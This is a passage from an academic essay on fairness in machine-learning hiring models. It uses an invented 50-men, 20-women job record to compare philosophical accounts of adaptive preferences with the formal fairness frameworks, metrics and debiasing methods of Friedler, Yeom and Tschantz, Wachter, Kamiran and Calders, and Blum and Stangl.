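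Something similar happened to British school-leavers in 2020, when their final exams were cancelled because of the pandemic and an algorithm adjusted the grades their teachers had given them. Stinson explains that the algorithm relied so heavily on each school's past results that a student could not get an A\* if the school had never produced one. Some students with A\* marks in their mock exams dropped to a C and lost places at elite universities. Whatever had held back earlier students at those schools was not evidence about the current students' ability.

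Developers can reply that they would never use sex or school alone, and that more facts about a person make the group matter less. The most informative fact about a candidate's interest is whether she applied. Suppose the developers train the model only on applicants. All 50 men who applied got the job, so men score 1. In the histories of discouragement, adapted wants, lost qualification and independent difference, all 20 women who applied got the job too, so women also score 1. Women score lower only in the history of exclusion, where 20 of the 50 who applied got the job, which gives them a score of 0.4.

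This considerably narrows the comparison with adaptive preferences. When a model ranks people who have already applied, other women's loss of interest need not count against the women who did apply, and any penalty in this example comes from employers' past refusals. Adapted preferences cause harm earlier, in systems that score people who have not applied, such as those that decide who sees a job advertisement or which candidates a recruiter contacts. If such a system shows the advertisement to few women because few women have held the job, some women who might have become interested never learn of the vacancy.

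### Wants that people stand by

Even a want that has clearly adapted, such as a love of the food someone grew up with, may deserve respect. Some philosophers therefore defend adaptive preferences and propose that the person's own appraisal should separate the good ones from the bad. If she reflects on the want and endorses it, it gives her as good a reason to act as any other. How much reflection this takes is hard to settle. A moment's thought is too little, since people can endorse confused ideas, but no one has full knowledge of every alternative.

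In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon discusses Ben Colburn's version of the test, which is whether a person could keep a want after discovering its cause. For example, a woman might give up science because a sexist teacher subtly undermined her. She does not believe that women are unsuited to science, so once she learns what happened, she no longer finds the teacher's influence a satisfactory explanation for her choice. She may find that she now values philosophy more and has good reasons to continue with it. If she finds no such reasons, she would probably be better off reconsidering.

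The test might divide the 30 women who lost interest in the well-paid job. Some would stand by the work they do instead. It would be presumptuous to treat these women's preference as a mere error in the data, and a correction based on the assumption that all 30 secretly wanted the job would be wrong about them.

But a thorough enough injustice can also shape the reflection. If the teacher had been more successful, the woman might learn the truth and still say that he was right, because science is not for women. Her want would pass the test. Begon accepts that the want may then be a sound guide to what is good for her as she now is, but denies that it shows what justice entitles her to. She makes the same point about a disabled person who has faced biased hiring, concludes that meaningful work is not really necessary, and puts relationships and hobbies first. This person may know exactly why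 their priorities changed, and the change may be sensible, but it would still be wrong to infer that they gave up work voluntarily or that the opportunity to work does not matter.

That answer seems right, and it limits what anyone should infer from a model's accuracy. A prediction that a woman would turn down a job may help a recruiter decide whether to call her, but it doesn't support the claim that the 50/20 division is fair.

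### Strict, loose and false

Historical bias is an adaptive preference in the strict sense when the gap in the record exists because restricted options lowered people's wants. It is one only in a loose sense when the restrictions changed what people did but not what they wanted, and it is not one when people did not adapt at all.

| History | What the women changed in response to closed options | Identification |
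|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Nothing: they wanted the job and applied | False |
| Discouragement | Whether they applied | Loose |
| Adapted wants | Whether they wanted the job | Strict |
| Lost qualification | Whether they trained | Loose |
| Independent difference | Nothing: no past restriction explains the gap | False |

Exclusion leaves a historical bias in the record without any adaptive preference, while an independent difference involves neither. An adaptive preference can also exist without historical bias. The young Nussbaum, for example, gave up on becoming the best opera singer in the world, though no injustice had stood in her way.

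The loose cases should have a separate name. Begon calls a decision such as the discouraged women's an adaptive choice, and distinguishes it from what the person would prefer if better options existed. She recommends giving people in this position the missing options, and asking them what those options should be, because there is no reason to doubt what they say they want. When people's wants have changed, she thinks they may also need a chance to discuss why the new options could be valuable to them. People who have lost qualifications need training as well.

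An employer who has only the record cannot tell which of these responses is appropriate. Even complete data on the present would not show whether people's wants adapted to limited options, in which case the bias is strictly an adaptive preference, or differ independently, in which case it is not. The example of the Indian villages suggests how one might find out, but that test required a change in the law, a random draw and two election cycles.

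## Observed space and construct space

The 50/20 record does not show how its gap arose, so an employer using a model trained on it has to assume something about the cause. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, worked out which assumptions justify which corrections. To do this, they separated what a decision-maker can measure from what the decision-maker cares about.

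### Three spaces

The construct space contains the qualities a decision should be based on, such as an applicant's ability. The observed space contains the features someone can record, and the decision space contains the possible outcomes, such as an offer or a refusal. In Friedler and colleagues' main example, a college wants students with grit, meaning passion and perseverance towards a goal. Nobody can see grit directly, so the college relies on a survey in which applicants describe themselves. An employer who cares how well applicants know the job may have to rely on their years of experience.

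An observed feature may be a noisy version of one quality, a mixture of several, or unrelated to any of them, and some qualities may not be reflected in the data at all. To describe what is lost between the two spaces, Friedler and colleagues define a distance between people in each. Two applicants are close in the construct space if they are truly alike for the purpose of the task, and close in the observed space if their files look alike.

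The distortion of a mapping *f* from one space to another is the smallest number ρ such that, for every pair of people *p* and *q*,

| *d*(*p*, *q*) − *d′*( *f*(*p*), *f*(*q*) ) | ≤ ρ

Here *d* is the distance in the original space and *d′* the distance in the new one. Suppose a test lowers everyone's score by ten points. All the distances stay the same, so there is no distortion. If the test lowers only women's scores by ten points, the distance between any two women stays the same, but the distance between a woman and a man can change by up to ten points.

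Group skew measures this kind of uneven treatment by dividing the change in distances between groups by the change in distances within them. The distance between two groups is the least movement needed to turn one group's distribution into the other's. For a yes-or-no quality, this is the difference in shares, which is 0.3 in the 50/20 record. In the test example, distances within the groups don't change, so the formula would divide by zero. Friedler and colleagues avoid this by first shifting every point at random by a small amount δ.

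They define structural bias as a skew between the construct space and the observed space that exceeds some threshold, and direct discrimination as such a skew between the observed space and the decisions. A process is non-discriminatory if the overall skew from construct to decision stays below the threshold. Their example of structural bias is the verbal part of the SAT, an American admissions test. Researchers found that its questions worked differently for African-American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of those students' ability.

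The separate definition of fairness concerns individuals and requires that people who are close in the construct space receive similar decisions. It doesn't constrain how decisions should compare for people who are far apart.

### Two assumptions and their consequences

Nobody can observe the construct space, so checking either property requires an assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues state two possible assumptions as axioms.

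"What you see is what you get" (WYSIWYG) is the assumption that the distortion between the construct space and the observed space is very small. "We're all equal" (WAE) is the assumption that all groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space. People may hold WAE because they believe the groups really are alike, or because they believe the groups differ for reasons outside their members' control and a decision-maker should therefore treat them as if they were alike. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but evidence about people's abilities could refute only the first belief.

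The axioms support different ways of making decisions. An individual fairness mechanism gives similar decisions to people with similar files. A group fairness mechanism gives each group nearly the same distribution of decisions, as under demographic parity.

Under WYSIWYG, an individual fairness mechanism guarantees fairness, because the total error is at most the sum of the distortion and the error the mechanism adds. Suppose two applicants differ by 0.05 in the construct space. If the distortion is at most 0.01, their files differ by at most 0.06. If the mechanism adds at most another 0.01, their decisions differ by at most 0.07.

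The guarantee fails when decisions are discrete. If an employer sets a cutoff at 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.501 gets the job and one who scores 0.499 does not, although the two are almost identical. The employer avoids this problem if nobody scores near the cutoff, or if offers are made by a lottery in which the chance of an offer rises gradually with the score. Otherwise, the guarantee covers the model's scores but not the job offers based on them.

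Under WAE, a group fairness mechanism guarantees non-discrimination. The groups are within some small distance ε of each other in the construct space, and the mechanism places them within ε′ of each other in the decision space. The distance between them therefore changes by at most the larger of the two. The change within groups is at least δ, because of the random shift, so

group skew ≤ max(ε, ε′) / δ

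This result assumes nothing about the observed space, so it holds however biased the record is. The bound is informative only if δ is large compared with ε and ε′, which depends on how the analyst sets up the calculation.

Without WAE, the same mechanism can wrong the better-qualified group. Suppose the construct is present qualification and, as in the history of lost qualification, 50 men and 20 women have trained for the job. An employer with 70 places who follows demographic parity hires 35 men and 35 women, so 15 trained men lose places to 15 untrained women. Someone who thinks the women missed their training through no fault of their own can still adopt WAE, and will then count the same selection as non-discriminatory, even though adopting WAE doesn't change how well trained the 15 men are.

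An individual fairness mechanism has the opposite weakness. If the record exaggerates a difference between groups, a mechanism that follows the record reproduces the exaggeration in its decisions. Friedler and colleagues conclude that choosing a mechanism requires choosing a view of the world.

For the 50/20 record, WYSIWYG implies that the construct space has the same gap of 30 as the data, and that a model may score men at 0.5 and women at 0.2. WAE implies that 30 women who belong in the record are missing from it. The two assumptions cannot both be true of a record with a gap this large.

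### Metrics and disparity amplification

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, restated the framework in terms that are easier to calculate with. Let *Y* be the recorded label, *Y′* the construct that the label stands for, and *Ŷ* the model's output. WYSIWYG then becomes *Y′* = *Y*, and WAE becomes the claim that *Y′* is statistically independent of the group. A model amplifies disparity if the gap in its output is larger than the gap in the construct. For yes-or-no outcomes this means

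| P(*Ŷ* = 1 | men) − P(*Ŷ* = 1 | women) | > | P(*Y′* = 1 | men) − P(*Y′* = 1 | women) |

Yeom and Tschantz say a worldview supports a metric if no model that passes the metric amplifies disparity and a model that predicted the construct perfectly would pass.

On this test, WAE supports demographic parity. It assumes that the groups do not differ in the construct, so any gap in the output is an amplification. WYSIWYG supports equalised odds, which uses the recorded labels to compare error rates between groups and so allows a gap that the labels contain.

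Each metric is unsuitable under the other's assumption. If WYSIWYG is true of the 50/20 record, a model that meets demographic parity has to make mistakes. At best, it is right about all the men but selects 50 women, 30 of whom should not be selected. It is then right about 70 per cent of the women, and its average accuracy across the two groups is 85 per cent. Yeom and Tschantz prove that no model that meets parity can do better, since parity limits this average to 100 per cent minus half the gap in the construct. If WAE is true instead, a model that reproduces the record exactly satisfies equalised odds while amplifying the gap from zero in the construct to 30 points in its selections.

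A third metric, predictive parity, requires that the people a model selects turn out equally well in each group, and likewise the people it rejects. Neither worldview supports this metric. Suppose a model assesses 100 men and 100 women. It selects 80 men, of whom 48 hold the job, and 20 women, of whom 12 do, so 60 per cent of those selected in each group hold the job. Among those it rejects, 2 of the 20 men and 8 of the 80 women hold the job, or 10 per cent in each group. The model satisfies predictive parity, although the gap of 60 percentage points between its selection rates for men and women is twice the gap in the record. Yeom and Tschantz prove that the gap in a model that satisfies predictive parity can be arbitrarily close to 100 points.

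Avoiding amplification is a weak requirement, because it concerns only how many people a model selects from each group. In the history of exclusion, a model could select the 50 qualified men and the 50 unqualified women. It would meet demographic parity but be wrong about every woman. Yeom and Tschantz accept this. They present their criterion as a way to show that a model is at fault, and accept that a model that passes may still be at fault.

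### Views in between

Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either worldview is ever exactly true. They therefore define a family of intermediate views with a parameter α between 0 and 1, the share of the recorded gap that also exists in the construct:

gap in *Y′* = α × gap in *Y*

The parameter α is the share of the recorded gap between groups that also exists in construct space. We're All Equal (WAE) is the case α = 0. What You See Is What You Get (WYSIWYG) implies α = 1, but the converse does not hold, because a record can have the right gap between groups and still be wrong about individuals. The corresponding test requires the gap in a model's outputs to be at most α times the gap in the record.

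Suppose the construct is present interest, and exclusion, discouragement and adapted wants each account for ten of the missing women. Then 40 women and 50 men are interested, so the true gap is 10 points and α is one third. An employer who assumes WAE and imposes full parity can achieve at most 95 per cent accuracy on average. One who assumes WYSIWYG may end up with a gap of 30 points, three times the true one.

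Yeom and Tschantz suggest that social research and public dialogue should determine α. That seems sensible for a mixed record, but the formula measures only the size of a gap, not its direction. If 60 women and 50 men would want the job under fair conditions, the gap is 10 points, the same as if the figures were reversed, and the test would pass a model that favours men by 10 points.

### When is the construct fixed?

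The women's interest is a construct that raises one problem more sharply than ability does. A restriction can change what people want, and the record can still describe those wants correctly.

In the history of adapted wants, 20 women want the job now. If the construct is present interest, the record is accurate for every woman, WYSIWYG holds however unjust the cause of their preferences, and a model that scores women at 0.2 does not amplify disparity. If the construct is the interest the women would have had without the restriction, the facts about them today are the same, but 50 of them count as interested, WAE holds, and the same model amplifies disparity by 30 points.

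The table gives the number of women with each quality in each history. The number of men is always 50, so WAE holds where the number of women is also 50. WYSIWYG holds where it is 20, because those 20 are the women who have the job.

| History | Qualified now | Interested now | Interested if the job had never been closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Discouragement | 50 | 50 | 50 |
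| Adapted wants | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Lost qualification | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Independent difference | 50 | 20 | 20 |

The last column is the one furthest from anything an employer could measure.

Friedler and colleagues' framework allows for such a choice, since they define the construct space by the qualities people have at the time chosen for the decision. In their college example, one admissions office looks for students who have achieved a lot by the time they apply. Another looks for potential at birth, regardless of how schooling affected it. A third wants the college to act as a social equaliser, and considers applicants as they would have been with the same class background. Friedler and colleagues connect these choices with the economist John Roemer's question of when in a person's life society should level the playing field.

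Choosing an earlier moment may not be enough for wants, however. It would work for Elster's fox, but many of the women Sen describes never formed the want, and nobody is born wanting to be a surgeon or an engineer. The construct then has to be what these women would want if they had grown up under fair conditions. Men who had grown up under those conditions might also want different things. WAE requires that the same share of men and women would want the job, but it doesn't specify whether that share is 50, 35 or 20 percent.

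It is easy to change constructs without noticing. In *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, Dunkelau and Duong (2022) describe the construct space as free of discrimination, so that it contains the grade a student should have received. Yet they argue that WYSIWYG holds even where teachers grade minority students unfairly, because earlier grades determine the final average and therefore explain it. That is true if the construct is the final average, but not if it is the grade a student should have received, which is how they introduced it.

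Their conclusion is more defensible than this argument for it. The systems they have in mind identify students at risk of failing so that the university can help them. To do so, the university needs an accurate prediction of who will fail as things stand, including those who will fail because of unfair grading.

The purpose of a decision can therefore help determine the construct. A recruiter who has to fill a vacancy this week needs to know who would take the job now. Someone deciding where to offer free taster courses needs to know who might come to want the job if it were open to them. Using a record of present interest would direct the courses away from the women the restriction affected most. But some decisions serve both purposes. A job advertisement fills a vacancy and tells people what is open to them, so its purpose does not determine which construct the advertiser should use.

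### Potential and life's bias

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, think the original framework conflates two things. They add a potential space, which contains the abilities a person could develop from birth, and keep the construct space for the abilities a person has actually developed. They use "life's bias" for whatever comes between these two spaces, and "measurement bias" for what Friedler and colleagues call structural bias.

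They illustrate the difference with an example from Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, in which women appear to repay loans less reliably than men. If bank clerks gave men more time to pay, the records misrepresent women who were as good at repaying as men, which is measurement bias. If more women are single parents with unpredictable expenses, the records may be correct, and the difference is due to life's bias.

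WAE then becomes two separate claims, since groups can have equal potential without having equal developed ability. In the 50/20 record, lost qualification is a clear case of life's bias, while exclusion produces measurement bias if someone uses the record to judge who is qualified. Adapted wants are harder to classify. They also arise between birth and the decision, but potential here means talents and dispositions, from which we can infer little about what a person would have wanted to do with them.

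Life's bias need not be unjust. Some philosophers hold that parents do no wrong by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if this gives those children an advantage, and the habit may be more common in one culture than another. Hertweck and colleagues therefore consider the rule that a decision-maker should impose demographic parity if and only if groups have equal potential and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias has caused the differences between them. They reject the rule because of two counterexamples.

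The first example concerns a painful congenital disorder that pollution makes more likely but to which everyone is otherwise equally prone. Discrimination has kept one group poor and living near chemical factories, so more of its children have the disorder. Treatment during pregnancy prevents it but causes recurrent migraines. A perfectly accurate test would send a larger share of the poorer group for treatment and so violate parity. But nobody could reasonably object to the test, because those who need the treatment would get it, the others would avoid the migraines, and any move towards parity would harm someone.

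In the other case, drones search for survivors of a flood. They save more lives per flight in the crowded city, where one group mostly lives, than in the suburbs, where another does. Hertweck and colleagues argue that both groups should have more equal chances of rescue, even if no injustice led anyone to live in the suburbs. They admit that this example is less conclusive, because making the chances more equal means saving fewer lives.

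The example of the disorder does not show that an accurate model of adapted wants is fair. It is convincing because pain and early death are bad for people whatever they have come to expect. Because of the restriction, the 30 women who lost interest in the job would not complain about a model that passed them over. If people's present wants determine whether they have a complaint, the model is acceptable for the same reason that Jayamma's low wage was acceptable to a welfarist.

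### Choice and circumstance

Much of the debate about these assumptions sets fairness to individuals against fairness to groups. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the real conflict is between worldviews. Suppose a college concludes that adversity lowers one group's SAT scores by an average of 100 points. It could act on that belief through a group measure, by imposing demographic parity, or through an individual measure, by treating an applicant from that group who scored 1,500 as similar to an applicant from outside it who scored 1,600. The individual measure is compatible with Friedler and colleagues' theorems because the college corrects the distances between applicants before applying an individual mechanism.

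If the college instead attributes the gap to personal choices, Binns suggests leaving the scores alone or using equal calibration, a group measure that requires a given score to mean the same thing in each group. The model that selected 80 men and 20 women shows a risk in that advice. If it returned scores of 0.6 and 0.1 instead of yes and no, the scores would be perfectly calibrated for both sexes and would average 0.5 for men and 0.2 for women, as in the record. But any cut-off between 0.1 and 0.6 would select four times as many men.

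Binns presents personal choice and unjust structures as the two ends of a spectrum. This is reasonable when a gap has several causes and each belongs near one end. Adapted preferences are harder to place, because a woman who turns down a well-paid job she no longer wants has made a choice, but an unjust structure helped form the preference behind it. Learning how much of the gap comes from choice would not help, since choice and injustice could each explain all of it. The employer has to decide whether a choice with such a history still justifies a gap.

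### Measuring what nobody can observe

One objection to the framework is that its axioms seem to rest on faith, because nobody can observe the construct space. Friedler and colleagues would agree that their axioms are assumptions, and Yeom and Tschantz say that a model often cannot be tested directly for disparity amplification.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, offer a partial reply from the social sciences, where researchers have long measured things they cannot observe, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status. Researchers infer these constructs from things they can observe, then test the inference by checking, for example, whether a measure covers everything relevant, agrees with other good measures of the same thing, and predicts what it should. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine the use of language models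 as judges.

These tests can expose a bad measure even when nobody has observed the construct itself. Jacobs and Wallach discuss a model that American health systems used to find patients for extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's care to measure need. Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients with the same predicted costs and found that their health differed. Cost was a poor measure of need because Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them. Only 18 per cent of the patients the model picked were Black.

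Once an employer has said what the construct is, it could test in the same way whether WYSIWYG holds for the 50/20 record. If the construct is present interest and the record came from a history of exclusion, a count of applications would show that having the job is a poor measure of wanting it.

The tests are less helpful when wants change. One test is to repeat a measurement, since a good measure should give the same result if the construct has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach note that different results can also mean that the construct itself changed, as when people grow shorter with age. Suppose 20 women say they want a job, employers open it to women, and a year later 40 say so. The first survey may have missed 20 women who wanted the job all along, as Baber would suspect, or their wants may have recovered after the job opened to them.

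Jacobs and Wallach also raise the more basic difficulty that defining a construct can itself be a value judgement. They discuss COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. The two sides had different ideas of what fairness is, though they seemed to be disagreeing about statistics. Jacobs and Wallach worry that stating such disagreements in mathematics hides them from the people they affect most.

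The same kind of disagreement arises over whether to measure women's present interest in the job or the interest they would have under fair conditions. Better surveys would show how many women want the job now, but not whether that is the right thing to measure.

Friedler and colleagues accept that values enter here. The 2021 version of their work, *The (Im)possibility of fairness*, is subtitled "different value systems require different mechanisms for fair decision making", and they want decision-makers to state their assumptions openly. Jacobs and Wallach likewise think people can keep measuring contested things but should say which understanding they are using. Stating a construct doesn't justify it, but it gives other people something definite to dispute. An employer who simply trains a model on the record has also made a choice, because having been hired in the past then becomes the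 quality that matters.

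## Which debiasing methods keep the recorded choices

An employer who decides to correct the 50/20 record can choose from many methods, which fall into three groups. Some keep the recorded choices and only try to stop the model from adding its own errors. Others repair the record by estimating what it would contain without some distortion. The rest replace the recorded choices with a target that does not depend on them. An employer can rarely tell which group a method belongs to from its name, and sometimes can't tell from its code.

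### The perfect-classifier test

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a test that sorts fairness metrics by how they treat the recorded labels. The test uses a perfect classifier, a model that predicts every recorded label correctly. A metric is bias preserving if a perfect classifier always satisfies it, and bias transforming if a perfect classifier can fail it.

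To apply the test, one substitutes the label *Y* for the prediction *Ŷ* in the metric's formula. Equalised odds requires, for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1,

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, men) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, women)

After the substitution, both sides equal 1 when *y* is 1 and 0 when *y* is 0, so the equation holds for any record. Demographic parity becomes P(*Y* = 1 | men) = P(*Y* = 1 | women), which depends on the record and is false for the 50/20 record.

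A perfect classifier selects the 50 men and 20 women who hold the job and nobody else, so it meets equalised odds. If the employer has to fill the same 70 places under demographic parity, it takes 35 men and 35 women. Even the most accurate selection then includes only 70 per cent of the men who hold the job, but all the women who hold it and 15 of the 80 who do not. This breaks equalised odds because both the true positive rate and the false positive rate differ between the sexes. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) points out that parity rules out a perfectly accurate predictor whenever the groups' recorded rates differ.

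| Metric | What it requires | Does a perfect classifier meet it on the 50/20 record? |
|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | Equal selection rates among people with the job, and among people without it | Yes, as on any record |
| Equal opportunity | Equal selection rates among people with the job | Yes, as on any record |
| Predictive parity | Equally reliable selections (Yeom and Tschantz's version adds equally reliable rejections) | Yes, as on any record |
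| Overall accuracy equality | Equal shares of correct predictions | Yes, as on any record |
| Fairness through unawareness | No use of a person's sex | Only if the other features predict every label |
| Conditional demographic parity | Equal selection rates among people alike in some chosen respect | Depends on the respect chosen |
| Demographic parity | Equal selection rates | No |

Wachter and colleagues applied the test to 20 metrics from a 2018 survey and classified 13 as bias preserving. Eleven of these pass without conditions. The other two require that the protected attribute not affect the model's predictions, so a perfect classifier meets them only if it doesn't need that attribute. The seven bias-transforming metrics include demographic parity and counterfactual fairness, which compares the decision a person received with the one they would have received as a member of another group.

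Nobody has a perfect classifier, but the test is still informative, because developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies their chosen metric. Suppose a model selects 80 per cent of the people who hold the job and 20 per cent of those who don't, whatever their sex. It meets equalised odds and selects 50 men and 32 women, a gap of only 18. Under equalised odds the gap in selections is always

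0.3 × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

so it grows towards 30 points as the model improves. The inaccurate model was more equal only because of its mistakes: it selected 16 women and 10 men who do not hold the job, and missed 4 women and 10 men who do.

The test depends only on a metric's formula, not on the history of the record. Equalised odds would still count as bias preserving if the difference between the sexes had nothing to do with past restrictions, even though there would be no historical bias to preserve. A bias-transforming metric does not always help either. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a lender that imposes demographic parity and so lends to people whose wages are too low for them to repay. The resulting bankruptcies could make inequality worse.

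Wachter and colleagues favour a measure based on conditional demographic parity as a fit for the aims of EU non-discrimination law. The results depend heavily on which condition is chosen. An employer who compares only applicants will find a gap if a group was excluded, but none if its members were discouraged from applying. That employer has in effect decided that a failure to apply needs no correction. Wachter and colleagues accept that such choices are political, and want developers to publish them with the results. Using equalised odds involves the same kind of choice, though it is less visible, because equalised odds is demographic parity conditional on the recorded label.

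### Dropping the protected attribute

The simplest intervention is to delete the column for sex before training, which leaves every label unchanged. This would be enough if the distortion could reach the model only through that column.

If sex was the only input, the model now gives everyone the same score, 70 in 200, or 0.35. But other features usually remain, and some carry information about sex. Suppose 80 of the men and 20 of the women belong to a sports club, and that among people of the same sex, members and non-members are equally likely to hold the job. Overall, 44 of the 100 members hold the job, compared with 26 of the 100 non-members, so a model without the column for sex scores them 0.44 and 0.26. Men then average about 0.40 and women about 0.30, which means that roughly a third of the original gap has returned through a feature that has no bearing on the job.

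Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, call this the redlining effect. As a baseline, they also removed the features most correlated with the protected attribute. That removes more of the gap but can also remove useful information, since a feature that differs between men and women may still help predict who can do the work.

Dropping the group attribute can sometimes correct for distortion in the recorded choices. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a bank whose labels mismeasure the true outcome. Of the methods it compares, only dropping the attribute and imposing demographic parity on the finished model's outputs were effective. This makes sense where the distortion depends on group membership and the other features are sound. A model that cannot tell the groups apart averages the distorted labels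 with the correct ones, and the correct ones may outweigh them.

### Relabelling and reweighing

Kamiran and Calders's own methods change the training data. In relabelling, which they call massaging, the developer first trains a model to rank everyone by how likely they are to have a positive label. The developer then changes the labels of the highest-ranked women without the job to positive, and those of the lowest-ranked men with the job to negative. The final model learns from the altered data. The number of pairs to change is

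*M* = gap × (number of women) × (number of men) / (number of people)

In a record where 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women have positive labels, Kamiran and Calders' method changes 0.3 × 100 × 100 / 200 = 15 labels in each group. Fifteen men lose a positive label and 15 women gain one, so each group ends with 35. They deliberately keep the total at 70 because they have in mind limited resources such as loans or university places.

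The new labels may be no more accurate than the old ones. Suppose the label is meant to show who is qualified, and employers wrongly recorded 30 qualified women as unqualified. At best, relabelling corrects 15 of these errors and creates 15 new ones by marking qualified men as unqualified. The 30 errors are now split equally between the sexes, which can help a model, but the data describe individuals no more accurately. If the women were no longer qualified, so that every label was correct, relabelling introduces 30 errors.

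The ranking can also bring in other biases. Kamiran and Calders illustrate the method with ten invented job applicants, five of each sex, of whom four men and two women have positive labels. One swap removes the gap by moving a positive label from a man who is not a native of the country to a woman who is. Before the swap, five of the six natives and one of the four non-natives had positive labels. Afterwards, all of the natives and none of the non-natives do. Kamiran and Calders do not mention this, and an invented example with ten people is weak evidence, but a ranking learned from biased labels is an unreliable guide to which of those labels are wrong.

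Reweighing alters the record less, because everyone keeps the same label and only their influence on training changes. If sex and the label were independent, women with the job would make up 0.175 of the record, which is the share of women (0.5) times the share of people with the job (0.35). They actually make up 0.10, so each of them gets a weight of 0.175 / 0.10 = 1.75. The same calculation gives women without the job a weight of about 0.81, men with the job 0.7 and men without it 1.3. In the weighted record, 35 per cent of each sex have the job.

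But 35 is only one possible target. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, reweigh on the assumption that the men's labels are correct and the women's are not. They increase the weight of women with positive labels until the ratio of positive to negative labels matches the men's. For the 50/20 record the factor is

*Z* = (50/50) / (20/80) = 4

so the 20 women count as 80, and the weighted record shows 50 per cent for both sexes. Kamiran and Calders's weights treat the total number of jobs as right and its division as wrong, whereas Blum and Stangl's treat the men's rate as right and the women's as too low. The recorded choices cannot decide between them.

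*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) gives reweighing a more ambitious justification. It treats the recorded labels as a distorted version of unobserved true labels, and proves that training on suitably weighted records is equivalent to training on the true labels, although possibly with a different mix of people. The weights correct the distortion only if the paper's assumption about how true and recorded labels are related fits the history. Otherwise, training on the weighted records amounts to training on labels that nobody ever had.

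### Constraining error rates and selection rates

Developers can also leave the data alone and restrict the model. They may look for the most accurate model that satisfies a constraint, or train a model as usual and then adjust its cut-offs for each group.

A constraint on error rates, such as equalised odds, defines a mistake as a prediction that differs from the recorded label. It generally keeps the recorded choices. It is the natural choice if the record is right but the model may serve women less well, for instance because the training data included fewer of them. It is also hard to verify once the model is in use. As Wachter and colleagues note, a bank seldom lends to people it expects to default just to test that prediction, so it never learns its true error rates.

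A constraint on selection rates, such as demographic parity, does not refer to the labels. The developer may still use the labels to decide which men and women to select, but not how many of each. If women and men are equally qualified, as they are under the WAE assumption, demographic parity can correct the recorded numbers; otherwise it replaces them without correcting them.

Kamiran and Calders prove that a perfect classifier can reduce the gap only by giving up a proportional amount of accuracy. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, replies that accuracy is always relative to the outcome chosen for prediction, which may contain the bias that the constraint is meant to remove. In the history of exclusion, a model that selects all 50 qualified women makes 30 mistakes when judged against the recorded choices but none when judged by qualification. The two claims are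 compatible because the theorem defines accuracy as agreement with the recorded labels. When those labels are right, the loss of accuracy is real, and Cofone denies only that there is a general trade-off.

### When an error-rate constraint repairs the labels

Blum and Stangl's main result is the best challenge to the perfect-classifier test. They show that a model trained on corrupted labels can learn the same classifier it would have learned from correct ones if it is required to satisfy equal opportunity, a bias-preserving metric.

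They compare an advantaged group with a disadvantaged group that makes up a share *r* of the population. In each group, the best classifier that the features allow selects the same proportion of people and is wrong about the same proportion, *η*, with its errors falling at random. Past bias then turned each positive label in the disadvantaged group into a negative one with probability *ν*, regardless of the person's features. The model may use different rules for the two groups, and it has unlimited data. Under these assumptions, the most accurate model that satisfies equal opportunity on the corrupted data is the best classifier for the true data, provided that

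(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*[(1 − *η*)(1 − 2*ν*) − *η*] > 0

Suppose employers refused 30 of 50 qualified women, as in the history of exclusion, and a developer reads the record as a list of who is qualified. Then *ν* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.5, and the condition holds whenever *η* is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

The simplest case has *η* = 0. Suppose every file includes the result of a practical test that the 50 qualified men and 50 qualified women passed and everyone else failed. Employers refused 30 of the qualified women, chosen at random. Without a constraint, the most accurate model rejects every woman, because only 20 of the 50 women who passed have positive labels. Rejecting all 50 produces 20 apparent mistakes, while accepting them all produces 30. The model would select 50 men and no women, a wider gap than the one in the record.

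Equal opportunity prevents this. A model that rejects all the women with positive labels must also reject all the men with positive labels, and that produces 70 apparent mistakes. If the model accepts a share *t* of those who passed in each group, the number of apparent mistakes is

50(1 − *t*) + 20(1 − *t*) + 30*t* = 70 − 40*t*

which is lowest at *t* = 1. The model therefore accepts all 50 qualified men and all 50 qualified women, even though 30 of the women's labels were wrong.

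Yet equal opportunity is bias preserving under the perfect-classifier test. The two results are consistent, because a perfect classifier of this record would have to pick out the 30 women whom employers refused, and no feature in Blum and Stangl's model makes that possible. Suppose instead that these 30 women had all taken a career break, and that nobody else who passed the test had. A model could then reproduce the record exactly, selecting 50 men and 20 women. It would already satisfy equal opportunity, so the constraint would have no effect.

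The table shows how many men and women the most accurate model would select in each case. The reweighing method is Kamiran and Calders's, and the number of places is unlimited.

| Method | Refusals random: men, women | Refusals follow career breaks: men, women |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 50, 0 | 50, 20 |
| Dropping sex | 50, 50 | 50, 20 |
| Reweighing | 50, 50 | 50, 20 |
| Equal opportunity | 50, 50 | 50, 20 |
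| Equalised odds | about 69, 50 | 50, 20 |
| Demographic parity | 50, 50 | Equal numbers, from 20 to 50 of each |

When refusals are random, a model that accepts all the qualified women accepts 30 of the 80 women with negative labels, or 37.5 per cent. Equalised odds requires it to match that rate among men, so it has to accept about 19 of the 50 men who failed the test. This is why Blum and Stangl find that equalised odds cannot recover the best classifier when labels are wrong in this way.

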